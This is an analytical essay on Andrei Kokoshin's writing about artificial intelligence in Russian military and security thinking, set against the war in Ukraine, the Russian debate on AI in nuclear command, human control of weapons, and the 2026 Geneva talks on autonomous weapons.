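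An artillery computer, for instance, needs equations for the flight of a shell. Nobody can write an equation for what a tank looks like, but a program can learn to recognise tanks from thousands of labelled photographs. Without a model, however, it is harder to predict when the program will fail, a drawback Kokoshin does not mention.

Kokoshin calls this "learning from precedents" and says it lets AI systems cope with unforeseen situations. The systems need as detailed and complete a set of past cases as possible. Developers, operators and analysts have to assemble it together, which is difficult and expensive. He adds that people often underrate what psychology, law and political science can contribute, particularly to systems that help leaders make decisions.

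Kokoshin is too optimistic about how well artificial intelligence would handle unforeseen situations. A system that learns from past cases is usually least reliable when a new case differs from all of them. Armies can collect plenty of photographs to train a system to recognize tanks, but there have been few crises between nuclear powers and no nuclear war between them, so such a system would have few precedents for the decisions that matter most to his other work.

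### Police work and emergencies

The article lists four uses of AI, drawn from a research project on technology for countering threats to the state and society. In law enforcement, Kokoshin wants AI to search large bodies of data for links between people and events, and to identify potentially dangerous people, partly from their outward behaviour. He raises no objection to this, but a serious one is that such a system could flag far more innocent people than dangerous ones. Suppose ten people in a city of one million are planning an attack, and a system correctly flags 99 percent of them while wrongly flagging 1 percent of everyone else. It will probably find all ten, but it will also flag about 10,000 innocent people, so only about one flag in a thousand will be correct.

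The second use is warning of natural and industrial disasters and responding to them. AI would search social media and messages from volunteers for early signs, and mark out the affected area using aerial photographs and footage from street and dashboard cameras. It would also help find people under rubble and model floods, earthquakes, landslides and wildfires. These are the most concrete proposals in the article. A false alarm here usually does much less harm than one in police work.

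The other two uses are information and cyber security, and the armed forces.

### A faster cycle of decisions

For the armed forces, Kokoshin is mainly interested in using AI throughout the command cycle. In this cycle, a headquarters collects and processes information, compares options and chooses one, carries out the decision, and checks that subordinates have executed it. He hopes AI will help commanders complete the cycle ahead of events.

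The gain depends on which stages become faster. In a cycle that lasts an hour, gathering and processing information might take 30 minutes, deciding 15, carrying out the decision ten and checking five. If AI makes the first stage ten times faster, the whole cycle still takes 33 minutes. The commander's 15 minutes, once a quarter of the total, are now nearly half of it, and anyone who wants to shorten the cycle further will try to cut that time next. So even a system designed only to process information puts pressure on the time people have to decide.

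Kokoshin worries about where this argument leads, though he does not make it himself. In the 2019 article he says the rapid development of AI brings substantial risks and calls for special research on them, above all for autonomous systems. In the 2020 article he says AI could create enormous problems for reliable human control of weapons, particularly fully autonomous systems that find and strike targets. He does not say in either article which decisions people must keep for themselves.

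In 2019, Kokoshin noted that some specialists compare the widespread use of AI with the arrival of combat aircraft or even atomic weapons. He called this a hypothesis that needs thorough study, but did not say what evidence would settle it. The two comparisons also suggest different speeds of change, since air forces needed decades of work on airfields, training and doctrine, while a handful of atomic bombs changed strategy within a few years.

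Vasily Burenok, a Russian specialist in weapons development whose definitions of cyberwar and information war Kokoshin uses, was bolder. In an article that Fink reviewed for the NATO Defense College in 2021, Burenok wrote that AI could radically change armed struggle and the contest of power between states. He also complained that it had become fashionable among Russian writers to call almost any automated system AI.

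### Cyberwar and information war

Burenok and two co-authors defined cyberwar in 2015 as the use of program code to destroy, disrupt or take control of physical objects and systems. Information wars are "content wars" that aim to change what individuals, groups or whole populations think. They are centuries older than the internet, which has made them more intense and effective. Russia's 2016 Information Security Doctrine puts both under the heading of information security, but Kokoshin thinks specialists are right to distinguish between them.

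Kokoshin thinks AI could recognise the early signs of a cyberattack on military or civilian targets and detect unusual activity in networks. In information war, he thinks it could help choose a strategy and tactics for social media. He mentions American attempts to write software that identifies bots spreading disinformation, uncovers organised campaigns and measures their effect.

The distinction works well for a virus that stops a power station or a rumour that spreads among voters, but less well for an intruder who makes a radar screen show missiles that do not exist. The intruder uses code to make an officer believe something false. This mixed case is the most dangerous for nuclear stability because the equipment may appear to work normally.

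Kokoshin also insists that neither activity is a war in the strict sense. War requires armed struggle, and he wants writers to put terms such as "cyberwar" and "trade war" in quotation marks. The distinction matters because a government that calls a network intrusion war has begun to justify an armed response. Mehdiyeva (2022), in *The Problems of the Applied Theory of War*, a review of his 2018 book, notes that he doubts that hybrid war is new but accepts cyber operations as an important addition to it.

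Kokoshin's 2020 discussion of the dangers of cyberspace draws mainly on American research. Cyber weapons are often cheaper than conventional ones, so even fairly small countries could mount large operations, and criminal and terrorist groups are likely to play a growing part. The risk of unintended damage is higher than with conventional weapons. Victims struggle to establish who attacked them, and a government may retaliate without knowing exactly where the attack came from.

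A third party could exploit this to set two nuclear powers against each other. The early detection that Kokoshin hopes for would only partly help, because a program that detects unusual activity in a network may not identify who is responsible. This adds to a problem already present in his 2021 escalation ladder, where a victim may be unable to tell whether an attacker is targeting its conventional or nuclear forces.

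### Artificial intelligence and the fog of war

Clausewitz wrote that commanders act in a fog of incomplete and unreliable information. He also described "friction", the accumulation of small difficulties that makes simple things hard in war. Kokoshin (2018), in *Actual Unreliability as a Factor of War*, maintains that both ideas apply fully to modern war, even with AI and large-scale data processing. Stress produces friction, and opponents deliberately add to the fog by using the latest technology for disinformation and bluff. Mehdiyeva reports that he adds in the 2018 book that different kinds of friction reinforce one another, so their combined effect is greater than their sum.

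The Russian analyst Oleg Shakirov surveyed his country's debate on AI and nuclear forces in the European Leadership Network's *Russian thinking on AI integration and interaction with nuclear command and control* (2023). According to anonymous study notes on Knowt, a website for students, the survey credits Kokoshin with the more hopeful view that AI should give leaders a high awareness of the political-military and tactical situation, and so reduce the fog of war even during active cyberwar.

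It is unclear from this second-hand account whether Kokoshin was predicting what AI will do or setting a goal for its designers. A goal would fit his other work, since one can try to reduce the fog of war without expecting to remove it. He certainly held both ideas at the same time, because the journals received his article on AI and his article on the fog of war eight days apart in December 2018. A prediction would be harder to reconcile with his warning that the enemy uses the same technology to deceive.

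In *Emerging and Disruptive Technologies Transform, but Do Not Lift, the Fog of War*, Kunertova and Herzog (2024) conclude that, on the whole, new technology has neither made the outcome of the war in Ukraine easier to predict nor made the battlefield easier to see.

Kunertova and Herzog write that wind, rain, cold and jamming all degrade small drones. Expert units hit their targets with up to 70 or 80 percent of their attack drones, but new units whose commanders owe their posts to political connections often manage only 10 to 15 percent. Drones also lose their advantage as the enemy adapts. Ukraine's large Turkish drones did well at first but then became vulnerable to jamming and air defences, and a widely used Chinese model endangered its users once Russian forces deployed a system that detects it. Kunertova and Herzog argue that exaggerated claims about new weapons add to the fog of war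 by widening the gap between what people expect and what the weapons do.

They set a high standard, because a technology can help soldiers see without making the war's outcome easier to predict. They write that drones give individual soldiers real-time intelligence and make artillery more precise. This reduces the fog of war, but only locally, and the effect depends on the weather, the enemy's countermeasures and the operator's skill.

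Russia's experience with command systems is a closer test of Kokoshin's hopes. CSIS's *How Russia Is Reshaping Command and Control for AI-Enabled Warfare* (2026) describes a project, begun in the early 2000s, to connect sensors, commanders and weapons in one digital system. The project aims to shorten the time between detecting a target and striking it, which is close to Kokoshin's faster cycle of command. But an important part of it, a tactical control system in production by 2018, had unreliable data links and was vulnerable to jamming. CSIS blames organisation more than technology, reporting that old state institutes were good at building missiles but poor at software, developers gathered requirements through paper questionnaires, and nobody clearly owned the data.

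The war pushed Russia towards smaller programs for particular tasks. By one Russian officer's estimate, drones now carry out up to 80 percent of the army's fire missions, so the most useful software connects drones with guns. The Glaz/Groza system does in minutes work that used to take hours. A drone operator marks a target on a screen, the software works out its coordinates, and a second program calculates how to aim the gun. After the first shell lands, the operator marks the point of impact and the program corrects the aim.

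This is Kokoshin's cycle from information to checking, completed for one gun and one target. It needs very little artificial intelligence because it relies mainly on the drone's position data and standard firing tables. His 2014 advice looks sound here, because the communications and targeting software made existing guns more effective. So does his point about civilian technology, since much of the new software comes from volunteers and civilian engineers.

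His point about precedents also holds up. In 2025 the war led the Defence Ministry to begin building a database of drone footage and strike results, with each operator's video linked to a personal number so that nobody can falsify the results. The ministry uses it to assess tactics and operators and to train AI models. It is the kind of detailed record that Kokoshin called for in 2019.

On a nine-point scale of technological readiness, the Russian military rates AI for analyzing images and sound at six to nine and AI for analyzing text at one to three. Russian AI is therefore far better at helping to find a tank than at helping to judge an enemy government's intentions. The political-military awareness attributed to Kokoshin's vision depends heavily on judging those intentions.

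Those low scores reflect the state of Russian military software more than the state of AI in late 2026. In 2019 language models could barely write a long, coherent text, but the best now write complex software and work alone on tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Russian developers are already adapting foreign models with freely downloadable weights, including Mistral, Qwen and Llama, so the gap may narrow. Better models will still depend on reports that an enemy may have forged, and they cannot discover a decision the enemy's leaders have not yet made.

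The hardest part of the claim to accept is that AI would reduce the fog of war even during active cyberwar. Many Russian units navigated and marked targets with AlpineQuest, a commercial map application for hikers. In early 2025 a version carrying spyware spread through unofficial channels and secretly sent users' locations, contacts and files to whoever planted it. AlpineQuest is not an AI system, but an AI system that combines data from many units would give an intruder even more to steal or falsify.

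## The Russian debate, Western readings and arms control, 2018 to 2026

### Two groups of experts

Shakirov found in his 2023 survey that the Russians who write about AI and nuclear weapons belong to two groups that rarely meet. Officers and engineers write about early warning, command and the maintenance of nuclear forces in military journals. Scholars of international relations, who have their own journals, write about strategic stability and arms control and tend to treat the same problems as diplomatic ones.

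Kokoshin's career spans both groups, but his writing on AI does not connect it to nuclear deterrence. The 2019 article on AI leaves out nuclear deterrence, and the 2024 article on deterrence leaves out AI. He appears once in the anonymous Knowt notes on Shakirov's survey, for the hope that AI will reduce the fog of war.

Much of the military research in those notes is modest. One group built a neural network in 2018 to predict when parts of missile systems would wear out, and tested it first on air-conditioning equipment. In 2015 researchers at the Peter the Great Military Academy proposed automating the logistics of mobile missile units. They expected automation to make information processing 2.8 times faster, decision-making only 1.3 times faster, and the whole management cycle 1.9 times faster.

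If the cycle had only those two stages, the share of total time spent deciding would rise from about 41 percent to 60 percent. The commander becomes the slowest part, as in Kokoshin's command cycle.

### People in the control loop

The commanders and engineers closest to Russia's nuclear forces want people to stay in control of them. General Sergei Karakayev, who commands the land-based missile forces, reportedly describes the system that delivers launch orders as automated but not automatic, because it needs human input. He rejects the idea that AI will make duty crews unnecessary. The military scholar Igor Fazletdinov holds that no level of AI should exclude people from the control of nuclear systems. Yury Anoshko, who heads a company working on early warning, would let AI do the mathematics and diagnose faults at radar stations, but would leave every decision based on warning data to people.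 He cites the film *Terminator* as a cautionary example.

For example, when North Korea launched a missile in March 2022, Russian equipment detected the launch automatically. Staff then analysed the missile's flight and, in the words of Shakirov's survey, made "the final decision on the validity of the launch". Similarly, the Don-2N radar near Moscow can track more than 100 ballistic targets by itself, but an operator must press the button to fire an interceptor.

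How much protection this gives depends on what the operator can see. Suppose a program raises ten false alarms, and an officer with separate radar data catches nine. If the officer's screen shows only the program's conclusion, all ten may get through, even with a person in the loop. In their statements, the officials specify who decides, but not whether that person can independently check the machine.

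The rule also does not cover every weapon at a missile base. The Dym-2 guns that protect some Russian missile sites can work under remote control or autonomously, so they may be able to fire on an intruder without a human decision, even though only people can launch the missiles.

Perimeter is a Cold War system for ensuring retaliation if the leadership can no longer act. The American analyst Samuel Bendett, whose paper Fox News reported on, takes its survival as a sign that Russia prefers semi-automatic control to full automation. Stefanovich, according to the Knowt notes, thinks that a fully automatic retaliatory strike is technically feasible and that handing the decision to machines could return to the agenda if strategic stability deteriorated quickly.

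### Firmer deterrence or an illusion of superiority

Defence Ministry researchers led by Protasov foresee two possible outcomes. In one, AI makes deterrence "universal" and stability absolute. In the other, a government wrongly believes that AI has given it assured superiority, and the risk of unintended escalation rises.

Better surveillance could strengthen or weaken strategic stability. If every nuclear power could see an attack being prepared, a surprise attack would be impossible and there would be less reason to strike first. But the same tools might persuade one government that it could find all of its rival's weapons. That belief would be dangerous even if it were wrong, because leaders act on what they believe and their rival has to guess what that is.

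Shanahan, a retired American general who once headed the Pentagon's AI centre, describes a version of the problem that does not depend on an illusion. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, he warns that AI able to locate submerged missile submarines reliably could erode a country's confidence in its ability to retaliate.

Michael Horowitz, an American political scientist, argued in 2026 that states confident of their second strike are less likely to use AI dangerously. In 2019 he, Paul Scharre and Alexander Velez-Green had similarly argued that governments that fear losing their second strike may accept riskier forms of autonomy. The logic of early warning supports both claims, because the fewer warheads a country expects to survive an attack, the more it gains from launching before the attack lands, and the more useful it finds machines that save minutes.

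This creates a circle in which one side develops AI to find submarines, perhaps only to protect itself, and the other loses confidence in its own submarines and automates part of its response. The first side then has to worry about the other's software as well as its missiles.

Russia's nuclear-armed underwater drone, Poseidon, fits the argument fairly well. Putin presented it in 2018 among new delivery systems that Russia developed in response to American missile defence. The Russian arms-control expert Vladimir Dvorkin worries that it feeds the arms race while adding little to the deterrent value of the existing triad. If he is right, Russia accepted the risks of an autonomous nuclear weapon for little additional deterrence.

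Kokoshin's view that a disarming strike on Russia is senseless ought to make him optimistic about human control, because a leadership that shared his confidence could keep people in charge. The growing fears that Kaushal and Dolzikova describe would give a leadership more reason to automate.

Stefanovich (2025), in *Disruptive Technologies as a Source of Strategic Destabilization*, doubts that anyone can call a technology stabilising or destabilising in itself, because much depends on how a government uses it and how its opponent responds. He expects AI to improve the analysis of data from satellites and early-warning radars, which should help leaders understand what is happening. Yet a rival may treat almost any new strategic system as an attempt to gain an advantage. In his example, American missile defence deployments led Russia to develop new delivery systems, which the United States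 then used to justify developing its own arsenal.

### How much AI will change war

Russian experts also disagree about how important AI will be on the battlefield. Baluyevsky and Pukhov (2026), in *The Digital War Is the New Reality*, expect it to "remain secondary for a long time". Baluyevsky co-wrote the 2021 escalation book with Kokoshin, and Pukhov directs a Moscow defence think tank. They attribute the revolution in warfare in Ukraine to small, cheap components and to communications networks, above all Starlink satellite internet. According to Russian figures from early 2025, drones caused more than 70 percent of military casualties.

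They also think the fog of war is dissipating, because drones and satellites reveal so much that armies can no longer secretly gather large forces for an attack. Baluyevsky disagrees here with Kokoshin, his co-author on other work. But the Russian tactics they describe suggest a limit to this transparency. Groups of two to four soldiers, camouflaged or otherwise concealed, creep behind Ukrainian lines to find drone operators and mortar crews. Such tactics would be suicidal on a fully transparent battlefield. Drones have made large formations easy to find, but Kokoshin is still right that the enemy adapts.

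The article has a second tension. Baluyevsky and Pukhov write that computing power will matter more than territory or resources in determining the strength of countries, and they expect Russia to fall behind in it. They also fear that much better missile defence, built on that computing power, could undermine nuclear deterrence. If they are right, AI will probably not stay secondary for long, because it is one of the main uses of computing power.

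Vasily Kashin, who directs a research centre at HSE University, where Kokoshin also works, is even more sceptical. In a column for Kommersant in October 2026, Kashin calls the "AI revolution" in warfare a dangerous illusion. He expects AI to be one stage in a longer transformation and the countermeasures to matter more, and he argues that the most powerful countermeasure is a nuclear explosion.

Kashin's reasoning starts from the Cold War, when armies planned to use shorter-range nuclear weapons to destroy troops physically. This would have achieved little militarily. A nuclear artillery shell might, with luck, destroy one company's position, and an explosion at or near the ground would do terrible environmental damage. A high-altitude explosion produces an electromagnetic pulse that damages electronics, but Cold War armies had hardened their main equipment and would have lost communications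 only temporarily. An army that depends on drones and AI is much more vulnerable to such a pulse. Kashin concludes that nuclear weapons, a mid-twentieth-century technology, could cancel out the main technology of the twenty-first century. Kommersant headlined its summary with a warning that AI could encourage the wide use of nuclear weapons.

Kashin identifies a real weakness, but such a strike would be very difficult to confine to a battlefield. In 1962 an American high-altitude nuclear test over the Pacific put out streetlights in Hawaii, some 1,400 kilometres away, and damaged satellites. A similar explosion today could blind the attacker's own drones, and perhaps satellites that warn of a missile attack. On Kokoshin's escalation ladder, the strike would then combine a nuclear explosion with what looks like preparation for a first strike. Kashin's column fits an older Russian worry. In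 2018 the political scientist Vadim Kozyulin argued that AI was blurring the line between nuclear and conventional weapons, so that nuclear weapons might take on tactical missions and conventional ones strategic missions.

Burenok, the weapons specialist, expects AI to change the whole contest of power between states, but he thinks it is easier to build an intelligent weapon than to automate the command of troops, according to Fink (2021) in *Russian Thinking on the Role of AI in Future Warfare*. Combat situations do not repeat themselves, so nobody can write algorithms for all of them, and automation so far only prepares information for the commander. This is a useful corrective to Kokoshin's faith in learning from precedents, since a precedent helps only if something similar happens again.

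Burenok also expected military AI to stay narrow, because a system with the range of a human being would be too expensive and inefficient. That forecast has held up poorly, since the strongest systems of 2026 are general-purpose models. He also warned that letting any system plan its own behaviour and change its own algorithms was "a very risky path", a concern that has held up better.

The official line is closer to Burenok's. Dmitry Shcherbinin, the deputy defence minister responsible for digital technology, told Kommersant in November 2026 that AI had already become a factor of military superiority. He described something more modest, a set of linked digital services called Svod that gives soldiers, from commanders to privates, information about the air, electronic and engineering situation. By September 2026 all six of Russia's groupings of forces used it to some extent. Shcherbinin stressed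 that Svod does not command troops automatically. He also said the enemy already uses neural networks and systems of cooperating AI agents to attack Russian information resources, which is the kind of threat Kokoshin wanted AI to detect.

Kokoshin's position falls between these camps. In 2019 he treated the comparison of AI with combat aircraft or atomic weapons as a hypothesis that needed study. Others have since been less cautious. In November 2026 the military commentator Yuri Knutov told the newspaper Argumenty i Fakty that AI was a worse threat than nuclear weapons. Judging by the evidence from Ukraine, Baluyevsky and Pukhov describe the war to date more accurately than Burenok does. Their forecast is much weaker, because AI has improved so quickly that "a long time" could prove to be a few years.

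### What Western scholars have made of it

Western scholars have paid attention to Kokoshin's work on escalation and the theory of war, but very little to what he says about AI. Fink's review, which introduces Western readers to Russian military thinking on AI, concentrates on Burenok and does not mention Kokoshin. Stefanovich's 2025 article does not cite him either. The neglect of the 2019 article is understandable, since it is only three pages long, but the neglect of the 2021 book matters more because its account of ambiguous cyberattacks is directly relevant to what could go wrong with AI in a crisis.

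In 2023, Anna Nadibaidze and Nicolò Miotto compared American and Russian official statements on military AI. They treat AI's effect on strategic stability as depending partly on what policymakers believe about the technology and about each other. They found that each government portrayed the other's AI as a threat, in a cycle of misperception that confidence-building measures might ease. Because the study covers official statements, it largely leaves out Kokoshin, who had long been out of office. Such statements may not reflect what officials believe, since those who want larger budgets have reason to exaggerate. The finding still matters, because public exaggeration can alarm a rival.

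Katarzyna Zysk wrote in a 2023 study for the Defense AI Observatory (DAIO) in Hamburg that Russian leaders regard AI as a necessity because they worry that rivals' technology could upset the strategic balance and threaten Russia's existence. They also hope AI will compensate for weaker conventional forces, which is roughly the role Kokoshin assigned to nuclear weapons in 2013.

In *Waltzing into uncertainty*, Zatsepina (2025) questions the assumption that human rationality can guarantee restraint in nuclear decisions once AI is used in early warning, command and intelligence. Automated threat detection and faster decisions make miscalculation more likely, especially when countries follow different logics of deterrence. For example, a Russian planner might intend a salvo of conventional missiles as the last warning Kokoshin describes, giving the opponent a final chance to stop. If the opponent's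 program had been trained on a different idea of escalation, it could classify the salvo as the start of a nuclear attack.

It is also unclear how much an outsider can learn from any Russian strategist's opinion. CEPA, a Washington think tank, divides the contributors to Russian strategy into ideologues, public strategists and practitioners, and hypothesizes that they mostly elaborate views set by the president and his close allies. Kokoshin's career is partial evidence that ideas can also pass from strategists to the leadership. He published his idea of pre-nuclear deterrence in 2003, eleven years before the Military Doctrine adopted a looser version. His views on arms control fit CEPA's hypothesis better.

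### One package

In his 2024 article, Kokoshin endorses Putin's demand that any talks on strategic stability cover everything that affects Russia's security as a single package. He does not appear to have proposed any limits on military AI or cyber weapons. The closest he comes is a call for research into the risks of AI and the 2021 book's recommendation of regular contact between senior officers.

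There is a good argument for a package that limits both warheads and missile defence. If a treaty cut the force in the earlier example by a third but did not limit missile defence, 160 warheads would arrive after a first strike instead of 240, and the opponent could reduce that number further by improving its defences. A country worried about its second strike has reason to refuse a deal on warheads alone.

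But a package can fail because of any one of its parts. If it contains five subjects and each has an independent 60 percent chance of agreement, the chance of agreement on all five is about 8 percent. Negotiators can improve the odds by trading a concession on one subject for a gain on another. AI is awkward to trade, though, because satellites can count silos but can't show which software a headquarters runs or whether an officer really checks its conclusions.

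According to the Knowt notes, General Valery Gerasimov, the chief of the General Staff, proposed a "new security equation" in 2021 that would add AI, outer space and cyberspace to the arms-control agenda. Kokoshin has not gone that far on AI.

Conditions for arms control have since worsened. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic nuclear forces, expired in February 2026. In September 2026 Stefanovich wrote that Washington seemed uninterested in discussing the newer, broader versions of strategic stability, including the "constructive strategic stability" that Beijing has proposed as a basis for relations with the United States. He still thinks lasting coexistence requires legally binding limits, because knowing an opponent's red lines is not enough. But without an American partner, the demand for a package mainly gives Moscow a reason to reject anything smaller.

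### The Geneva talks and smaller steps

The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons tested whether Russia would accept separate rules for military AI. They take place under a convention on conventional weapons, so they do not cover nuclear command. The convention has 128 member states and works by consensus, so any of them can block a decision.

A group of government experts met from 31 August to 4 September 2026. The Washington Post reported that Russia and the United States had effectively blocked preparations for a binding agreement and had several provisions on human control removed. Kozyulin defended the two countries in an interview with Lenta, saying they were trying to rid the text of value judgements and bring it into line with existing humanitarian law. He asked how anyone could turn respect for human dignity into specific treaty provisions.

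This objection to vague drafting is reasonable, but it does not explain what happened in November. Løvold (2026) reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that a clear majority at first backed negotiations on a binding protocol by 2028. Løvold works for Lex International, an advocacy group that wants a treaty, and his account of the closed sessions relies partly on what delegates told him. He writes that Russia's delegation reportedly said it had no instructions to agree to negotiations of any kind. In the early hours of 21 November, it objected to the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", and both were removed.

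ABC News (2026), in *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, reported that the members agreed to "elaborate" an instrument by 2028, without committing to binding rules. Stanciuc (2026), in *You cannot hold a machine accountable*, likewise attributes the failure to start formal negotiations to Russia. Activists also blamed the United States, which wants fewer limits on developing such weapons. Russia objected to the word "negotiate", which is not a value judgement, so Kozyulin's defence does not cover that objection. The outcome also does nothing to ensure reliable human control of weapons, which Kokoshin worried about in 2020.

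Russia's refusal is odder in the nuclear field, where its commanders say they already keep people in control. The American and Chinese presidents affirmed in November 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Stefanovich considers American efforts to promote "meaningful human control" rather cynical, given American plans to use AI in nuclear command, and says they don't take into account how sensitive the subject is. But Russia would give up little by promising to keep doing what Karakayev describes. It would be harder to prove it was doing so without revealing how its command system works.

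Stefanovich suggests that each country start by stating unilaterally what it considers acceptable and what would lead to rapid escalation. He would also like some transparency about the chain of decisions between operators and weapons, and about how staff use decision-support programs in early warning. He and Shakirov both favour a shared glossary, which would also help within Russia, where people disagree about what counts as AI. Shakirov also proposes "fear-mapping", in which the nuclear powers list the disasters they expect from AI, work out how each could happen and look for ways to prevent it.

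Shakirov's most useful idea for the problems Kokoshin describes is to extend an old arms-control rule. The Soviet Union and the United States promised not to interfere with the satellites and other technical means each used to verify treaties. Shakirov asks whether the nuclear powers could apply the same principle to AI in their nuclear systems and agree which targets are off limits to cyberattack. Early-warning networks would be the obvious place to begin, because a country that does not plan a first strike gains nothing from making its opponent's warnings less reliable. As with other cyberattacks, it would be difficult to identify the culprit, and even a government that did so might not know whether the intruder meant to spy on its warning system or disable it.
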